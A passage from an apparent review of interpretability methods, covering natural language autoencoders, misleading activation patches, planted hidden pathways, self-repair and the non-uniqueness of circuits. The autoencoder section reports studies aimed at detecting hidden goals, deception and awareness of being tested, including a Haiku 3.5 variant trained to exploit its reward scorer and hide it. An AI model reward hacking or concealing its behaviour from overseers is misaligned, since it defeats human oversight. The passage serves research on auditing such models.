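3. If the part about softening bad news does change the rebuilt vector, the score depends only on whether the vector moves closer to the original. A false claim that moved it equally close would score just as well.
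4. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that the description identifies the state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does.
5. Testing the explanation requires changing the state and checking whether the model's behavior changes as predicted, as when researchers replaced Texas with California.
6. For hidden goals, deception and awareness of being tested, which are the main reasons for building the tool, a production model provides no known answer to check against.

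The false-description experiment supports the first four steps, at least for claims about the input. But while the argument shows that a high score isn't enough to establish that an explanation is true, it doesn't show that explanations of what a state does are usually wrong. True claims might still tend to produce better reconstructions, as the deletion test suggests. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text simply tend to produce vectors closer to the original, and that the deletion test included no claims about the model's processing.

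Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then check them by other methods, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. For instance, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Russian came up in the descriptions long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

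These checks address the objection for the findings they cover, because either could have failed. They don't show how reliable unchecked descriptions are, since the researchers chose which findings to pursue.

The evidence on awareness of being tested is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions referred to testing more often in safety and capability evaluations than in ordinary use. Steering the model toward or away from such awareness made these references more or less frequent, and more realistic prompts tended to reduce them. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows these changes, but a state that represents artificial-looking prompts would follow them too. The results therefore don't establish that the state is a belief about being tested.

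In one experiment with a known answer, researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its weights contained the same information, and its text might have come partly from them instead of the activation. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary version of Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two sources.

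Šekrst and Geld propose making the rhyme experiment a routine check. The researcher edits a claim about what a state does, rebuilds vectors from the original and edited explanations, and steers the model with the difference. The model's behavior can support or contradict the claim only if the edit changes the rebuilt vector; otherwise, the claim remains untested. Even a successful edit may have several interpretations. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" could work by altering a belief about rewards or by acting like a new instruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's public announcement of the method, says that it "does speak for itself", which is hard to reconcile with the need for these checks.

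### Choosing between true and false accounts

Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from the NLA's descriptions. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, with one or two details changed. Another model then tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's description. A score of 0% means the description helps no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% means the model always picks the true account.

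The description raised the score by only 12%, and by about 25% in a similar test with Gemma-3-12B. The score was 92–100% with the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account was about. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, although these accounts concern the input rather than the model's processing.

Another test concerned processing. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option, and Denamganaï ran the same questions without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could partly detect this from the activation. On one set of questions, it ranked a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. At the one token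 position tested, the NLAs therefore left out information that the activation contained and that an overseer would want. Descriptions of other positions might mention the hint.

### Predicting latents from their descriptions

Like a sparse autoencoder's encoder, a verbalizer receives as input the activation it helps rebuild, so a high FVE doesn't show that anyone could predict the description from a new input. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this kind of prediction with the latents of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. Given a short text and a written description of a latent, Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether the latent was active at the last token. The autoencoder has about 131,000 latents, of which around 50 are active at a time.

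| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognize active latents | 42% recognized, or 34% with descriptions based only on the strongest examples |
| Recognize inactive latents | About 90% recognized, which leaves about 13,000 false positives |
| Predict the strength of active latents | Correlation of 0.1–0.2 with the real strengths |

In preliminary experiments, replacing the encoder entirely with such predictions almost completely destroyed the model's performance. False positives are the largest problem. EleutherAI estimates that the predictor would have to correctly identify at least 99.9% of inactive latents, and Paulo and Belrose later had the same problem when they rewrote a layer of Pythia. Raising the confidence threshold to 99.9% didn't solve it, because the predictor still selected about 170 latents, and these rarely included any active ones.

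Missing some active latents does less harm. Strong latents are easier to recognize, and keeping only the strongest 20%, at their real strengths, changed the model's output by an amount of the same order as using all of them. A predictor with 70 billion parameters recognized 44% of active latents, hardly more than the smaller one. Giving the smaller predictor a measure of how reliable each description had been in earlier tests raised its share to 58%. Newer models and more detailed descriptions might do better.

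The warm start of an NLA comes closer to this test than the finished system, because Claude writes its descriptions from the input without seeing the activation. In the Qwen experiment, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.61 from those descriptions. But the descriptions often quote the end of the input, and the reconstructor can process the quoted words with the target's own layers. A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add up fixed directions, so in EleutherAI's test the written descriptions must supply all the information about which latents are active.

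## Correct outputs produced by the wrong internal route

In all these tests, an output that matches the prediction supports the explanation only if the network produced it through the computation it uses on ordinary inputs. An inserted state can lie outside the natural distribution (the states the network reaches without intervention), and later layers may process it in ways they never process a natural state.

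Even swapping in numbers from real runs can produce a state outside the natural distribution. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

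### A three-neuron imitation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which a swap gives the right answer by the wrong route. The network receives a number $x$, computes three neurons and outputs $x$ again:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input, but it is disconnected, because its outgoing weight is zero. The second is dormant: it is 0 on every input but would affect the output if it had any other value. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

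| What the experimenter swaps | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction in the fifth row combines the disconnected and dormant neurons. The base and source states differ along it because the first neuron differs, and the swap spreads that difference over both neurons, so the second rises to 2. The output is 5, as if the network had received the source input. But no input ever sets the second neuron to 2, and the third neuron still holds the base's 1. Comparing the swap's effect with that of patching the whole state can reveal inflated learned effects, but it doesn't help here because, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, the two effects are equal.

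The same thing can happen whenever the inputs differ along a disconnected direction and a dormant direction can change the output. If the swapped direction lies at an angle $\alpha$ from the disconnected one, the change along the dormant one is proportional to $\cos\alpha \sin\alpha$. This is greatest at 45°, so a search that rewards changes in the output will favor an equal mixture of the two directions.

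### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal to the name movers in layers 9 and 10 whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier experiments had found no significant role for it.

The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for the signal in this MLP's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after the layer. They patched along each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, which should make the model favor the wrong name. The table shows how much the patch reduced the logit difference, with the share of answers it flipped in parentheses. A reduction of 100% would leave no preference between the names on average.

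| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | −8% (0%) | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) |
| Residual stream | 123.6% (54.8%) | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one learned direction inside it nearly halved the logit difference. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons can't affect anything later. The part of the learned direction that lies among them does nothing by itself, but removing it eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later component. Removing the part of the direction learned there that doesn't affect the name movers left most of the effect intact.

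Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates. In another experiment, the researchers ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network rather than on what it learned.

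Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most unused MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, because the MLP's neurons will reflect the signal passing through the residual stream and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed its answer about a landmark's location, such as from Paris to Rome. This could explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

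### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information over many neurons.

They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because even the third neuron in the small network fails it. Its direction splits into a part that can't affect the output and a part that can:

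$$(0,0,1) = (0,-0.4,0.8) + (0,0.4,0.2)$$

Swapping with only the last vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect, but this leaves the vector at its reduced length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but the swap then gives 5 again. The imitation also gives 5 after the same rescaling, so the test still can't distinguish the two. This is because the network has one output, and only one direction can affect it. The test is more informative on GPT-2's MLP, since it has 768 outputs.

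They also interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their replication, DAS flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They warn that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage without affecting behavior. For example, it falls by half if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the model's average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three mainly read it, so one component wouldn't normally flip the answer alone.

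The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others. A direction that makes the model return the source's answer for one pair may not represent anything general.

The deeper disagreement is about which parts an explanation may use. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the axes of the three-neuron network makes the imitation take over the third neuron's role, and that GPT-2's MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel, which a whole-MLP patch would miss. They consider such a pair unlikely because almost every MLP layer in that position would need one, even a layer with random weights. Rotating the axes across a real transformer would also mix attention heads with MLP layers, which seem to do different work. These arguments rest on plausibility, and neither paper has a measurement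 that settles the matter. Both groups agree that the direction in the residual stream carries the position signal.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a more general version of the problem, in which the directions that separate the inputs need not be perpendicular to those that steer the output.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues ask whether an edited state is one the network could reach and, if not, whether this matters for the claim being tested. They compared natural and edited states for three methods:

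- adding an average difference between two conditions, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments on binding
- replacing states with sparse autoencoder reconstructions
- swapping directions learned by DAS, in the earlier price-range task

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They don't conclude from this that the earlier findings are wrong, since some divergence is harmless.

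They call a change $v$ harmless to many claims if later layers respond to it as they would to no change. If $\psi$ is the computation from the edited layer onward,

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every natural state } x$$

Small changes within an activation plateau come close to this. As another example, if later layers use only a variable's sign, replacing a large positive value with a small one may create a combination of values that no input produces, but it won't change the behavior.

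Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural states but influences the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues give an example with four numbers $(a, b, c, d)$ and three neurons. The network answers "A" if the neurons' sum is above zero, and each neuron outputs zero when its formula is negative:

| State | $0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5$ | $b - 0.5$ | $a + b - c - d$ | Answer |
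|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit adds the average difference between A states and B states. It changes the answer to "A" as predicted, but only through the third neuron, which is inactive on every natural state. Moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three neurons are then zero, and the answer returns to "B".

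An edit can also cause a dormant behavioral change, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", and a number supplied by the context. The edited state gives "A" when this number is 0.7 but "C" when it is 0.8, although natural states never give "C" when the number is below 1. An experiment that never tries the higher value would miss the change.

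A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally computes its answer, but it may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output.

**A loss for staying close to natural states.** To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each edited state $\hat h$, they average natural states that have the variable values the edit should produce. With $h_{\text{CL}}$ for this average, the term is

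$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

In the price-range task, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version that acts only on the relevant directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Its directions also transferred better to classes absent from training. But the term penalizes both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues note that hidden pathways may remain even when the distance is smaller.

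### Pathways planted in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successes come from hidden pathways, so there is no answer key for testing a detector. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created one by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer at the final token and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but an intervention can push $x$ past the threshold.

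The planted units affect the output through either new neurons, one existing neuron, 64 existing neurons, or 128 existing neurons that each stay within their normal range. In the last case, only the combination of values is unnatural.

The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, average differences and several versions of DAS. They computed each result once with the pathways on and once with them off. If an intervention gave the predicted answer only when the pathways were on, it had succeeded by the wrong route.

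One group of detectors measured how far the inserted state was from natural states at the same site. Liu and Chen's own detector instead examines what happens in later layers:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Carry out the intervention and record the logit difference $D$.
3. Repeat it while clamping every later neuron to its range for the answer the intervention produced. Record the new logit difference, $D_{\text{clamped}}$.
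4. Divide the lost margin by the model's typical margin:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|D_{\text{natural}}|}$$

If $D$ is 3, clamping changes it to −1 and the typical margin is 4, the score is 1.

The next table shows how well the detectors separated wrong-route successes from genuine ones on the "he" or "she" task. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-route success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. "Visible" pathways are the three types that can push neurons out of their normal range.

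| Model | Distance to nearest natural state, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

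Distance did worse than guessing because wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. In the "is" or "are" task, distance scored between 0.20 and 0.62, so it was at best a weak signal there too.

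Across both tasks, clamping scored 0.82–1.00 on visible pathways. Some of this success comes from the test's design, since clamping a new, normally silent neuron to zero nearly repeats the procedure that defines the right answer. In-range pathways are a fairer test, and clamping mostly failed on them. The last column shows results with an added step that first moves each layer's activity toward nearby natural activity. This step helped considerably in the Pythia models, but no detector was reliable for Qwen on this task.

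Scores for individual setups can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC changed by 0.21. The table's figures are averages over several setups.

### Suspicious successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, which had no planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if its score was above 1, meaning that activity outside the normal ranges supplied more than a typical margin. For whole-state patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

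Another experiment used restricted DAS, which must avoid both the direction that DAS normally learns and one or more of the directions in which states vary most. If the excluded directions contain the whole genuine signal, any success must come from elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9B, with one high-variance direction excluded, restricted DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes was suspicious, so the genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

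In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on "is" or "are" were suspicious with one high-variance direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, about 30% in each case. On "he" or "she", the share was 12–14%. All these cases came from edits at the final token and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because there is no answer key for an unmodified model and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

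The low figures for ordinary interventions don't rule out hidden pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same cutoff detected 80–94% of wrong-route successes that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position.

### Precautions that the evidence supports

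Researchers often check only whether the inserted states look normal, but later layers should be tested too. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. This makes general disruption unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The study also found that equally large shifts at the next token position had a markedly different effect. That is better evidence against general disruption, although a hidden pathway could still be specific to one position. A clamping test examines the route more directly, and researchers can plant known pathways to learn which kinds the test detects.

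Patching the residual stream is preferable to patching inside an MLP layer, but it doesn't rule out a wrong internal route. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because every update to a token position passes through it. Patching there also avoids the many disconnected directions inside an MLP layer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. However, Liu and Chen made all their edits in the residual stream, and many still activated planted pathways. For an edit inside an MLP, patching the whole MLP and removing the disconnected part are useful additional checks.

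**Keeping edits near their natural strength reduces the risk of getting a correct output by the wrong route.** Liu and Chen scaled some DAS edits by up to four times. Even when DAS had learned its direction on the unmodified model, visible pathways supplied most of the margin in 39–63% of its successes on "he" or "she" in the Pythia models. Liu and Chen don't break this figure down by edit strength, but stronger edits are more likely to cross a threshold that natural states never reach. The exaggerated edits common in circuit tracing carry the same risk.

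Learned directions need especially careful checking. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with visible pathways present, these pathways supplied most of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on "he" or "she". On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, however, visible pathways still supplied most of the margin in 92–100% of the remaining successes. The penalty helps when the search can reach the genuine signal, but it doesn't make success outside that signal trustworthy.

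## Why several explanations can pass the same test

Suppose a rebuilt state reproduces a network's behavior, and does so through the route the network normally uses. To conclude that the rebuilt parts are the mechanism, a researcher still needs four premises:

1. The parts are sufficient to produce the behavior.
2. No other set of parts, and no other algorithm, would pass the same test.
3. The tested inputs and interventions are representative of the ones the conclusion is about.
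4. The parts do what the researcher's description says they do.

A reconstruction test directly supports the first premise, but only for the inputs tried. It bears on the second only if someone looks for rival explanations. It supports the third to the extent that the sample was well chosen, and the fourth only if the researcher also changes the parts and predicts the results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for models that refuse harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, this shows that interventions there affect refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is the refusal mechanism or that the effect would carry over to new ways of tricking the model.

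The fourth premise can fail even when the other evidence looks good. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options in questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut its margin for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive and carried over to new questions. However, replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on the neurons' usual output, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

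### Two paths through an OR gate

The second premise fails in a very small network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and sets the others to zero.

| Circuit | Reproduces the output alone? | Does removing it break the network? | Predicted output for $X=0$ with $A$ set to 1 | Predicted output for $X=0$ with $B$ set to 1 |
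|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ | Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

As in the earlier logic-gate example, each node is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a sufficiency test accepts three circuits: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out only the last of these. $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie between them.

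Intervening on single nodes does distinguish the candidate circuits. In the real network, setting either node to 1 makes the output 1, and only the circuit with both nodes predicts this in both cases. These are interchange interventions, since each node takes the value 1 on the source input $X=1$. We knew which interventions would distinguish the candidates in this example, but finding them in a large network, where a path may be active only in some contexts, is an open problem.

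### Redundancy and self-repair

Language models contain redundant paths too, such as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. This makes it unclear whether to attribute the answer to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the one that compensates.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without counting its influence on later components. They defined

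$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in many of the later heads of several model families. Later components usually made up for only part of a head's loss, but they might repair it almost fully on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the logit even rose above its original value. Multiplying a necessity score by a fixed factor therefore can't correct it for self-repair.

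Some self-repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final state by a number $S$ proportional to the state's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the state shortens it, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and the remaining contributions grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

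If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale would hide more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the repair of direct effects.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes a different account, in which later components already oppose the head in the intact model and ablating the head removes that opposition. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head writes. Ablating the head removes both the 3 and the neuron's −1, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The measured self-repair is 1, although no component has taken over the head's job. Which account is correct affects the explanation, because only a true backup is a second path that a complete circuit should include.

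Ablating a backup has little effect while the main path still works. To find backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks components by how much their ablation effect grows once the main set is ablated. On the indirect-object task, the method recovered the known backup heads and substantially reduced the circuit's incompleteness.

### Counting the explanations that pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to enumerate the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks for "either input, but not both", and another for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

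They tried both common ways of finding an explanation:

- **Starting from circuits.** They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then labeled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fit its activations. There were 535.8 valid labelings per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.
- **Starting from algorithms.** They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could store the intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and 159 different mappings did so without being part of a larger one.

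As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These networks are an extreme case because a function of two binary inputs leaves little to explain. Consistent with this, training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. But Méloux and colleagues left out dense circuits in the larger experiments, so the counts of circuit interpretations are too low. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

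Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for different circuits that do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each chose the right name on every prompt with all other connections set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random circuits of the same sizes. Over 20 searches, the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

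The test these circuits passed was fairly weak, since they only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits selected for the task with circuits selected to match the model's whole output distribution. The least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections when selected for the task and 34% when selected to match the whole distribution. Circuits that must reproduce more of the model's behavior therefore differ less, although 34% is still far from a unique answer. Chen and colleagues also believe that all these circuits are active in normal operation, but success in isolation doesn't establish that, because a subnetwork may be able to do a task without contributing much to it in the intact model.

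Yavuz looked for rival explanations within a single group of neurons. The interpretability company Goodfire had shown that removing 18 neurons makes Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz produced a similar effect in three smaller models by replacing the values of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The models preferred the simpler question's answer in 28 of 32 cases, and replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

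Such pairs were more common when the model's original margin was small. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. It is plausible, though, because many disturbances can reverse a small margin. Values copied from unrelated questions also reduced the margin considerably, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

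### Minimality, stronger tests and equivalence

One response to these results is to choose the smallest explanation, but this rule produces ties and tends to hide redundancy. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that the smallest faithful circuit includes only one connection from each OR gate, so it omits the backups.

Searches may not find the smallest circuit anyway. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with three hidden units and an input $x$ between 0 and 1:

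$$v_1 = \max(0, x), \quad v_2 = \max(0, x), \quad v_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = v_1 - v_2 + v_3 = x$$

Removing any one unit changes the output to 0 or $2x$. A search that removes one unit at a time therefore stops immediately and keeps all three, although $v_3$ alone gives the right output.

Another response is to use stronger interventions. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that pass perfectly, and in the OR gate example, only one remained. But Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed every interchange intervention they tried. Stronger tests also help little if the researcher allows more flexible alignment maps too, since an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to the network.

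A researcher can instead accept several explanations and report them as a set. For the OR gate, a researcher who uses only the sufficiency test can conclude that either path is enough. This may be all an engineer needs to predict or control a model, but it is less satisfactory if the explanations give different predictions for new inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so a researcher can't assume that rival circuits are versions of the same mechanism.

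Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models share an explanation without first stating what it is. Their principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test has three steps:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged.
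2. Check whether each model's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "similar" means that a linear map can convert one set of states into the other.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and count the number of comparisons, $s$, in which the model's own variant is closer. Each repetition has two comparisons, one for each model.

The score is $1 - |s/n - 1|$. If the models' own variants are closer half the time, $s = n$ and the score is 1, because the states don't distinguish the models. If the models' own variants are always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

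On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. A high score could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But the test relies on a circuit to decide which components are safe to alter, so the same uncertainty about which circuit is right would affect it.

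### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can check their methods on networks whose mechanism they chose. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to follow specified circuits, so their weights are more like those of ordinary models than Tracr's are.

Sun and Toneva used hand-coded networks to check their score. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, then made 100 different networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the two that count. The score can therefore detect both exact matches and broader similarities, at least when the algorithms are hand-coded.

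A method that fails on networks built to implement a known program is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere. Passing is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that a trained language model has one compact mechanism to find. Chen and colleagues point out that these benchmarks count only one circuit as correct, so a method that returned a different circuit with the same behavior would lose points. That penalty is right if the aim is to recover the program, but it doesn't help us choose between two circuits when there is no program to compare them with.

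Networks known to have no relevant mechanism provide the opposite check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $T$ is the score of the explanation and $B$ is the number of random copies, the estimated $p$-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies scoring at least } T}{B + 1}$$

In one test, probes trained to read a review's sentiment from BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the network. Comparing a network with randomized copies can rule out an explanation that would fit almost any network, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit only the trained one.

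### What statistical certification covers

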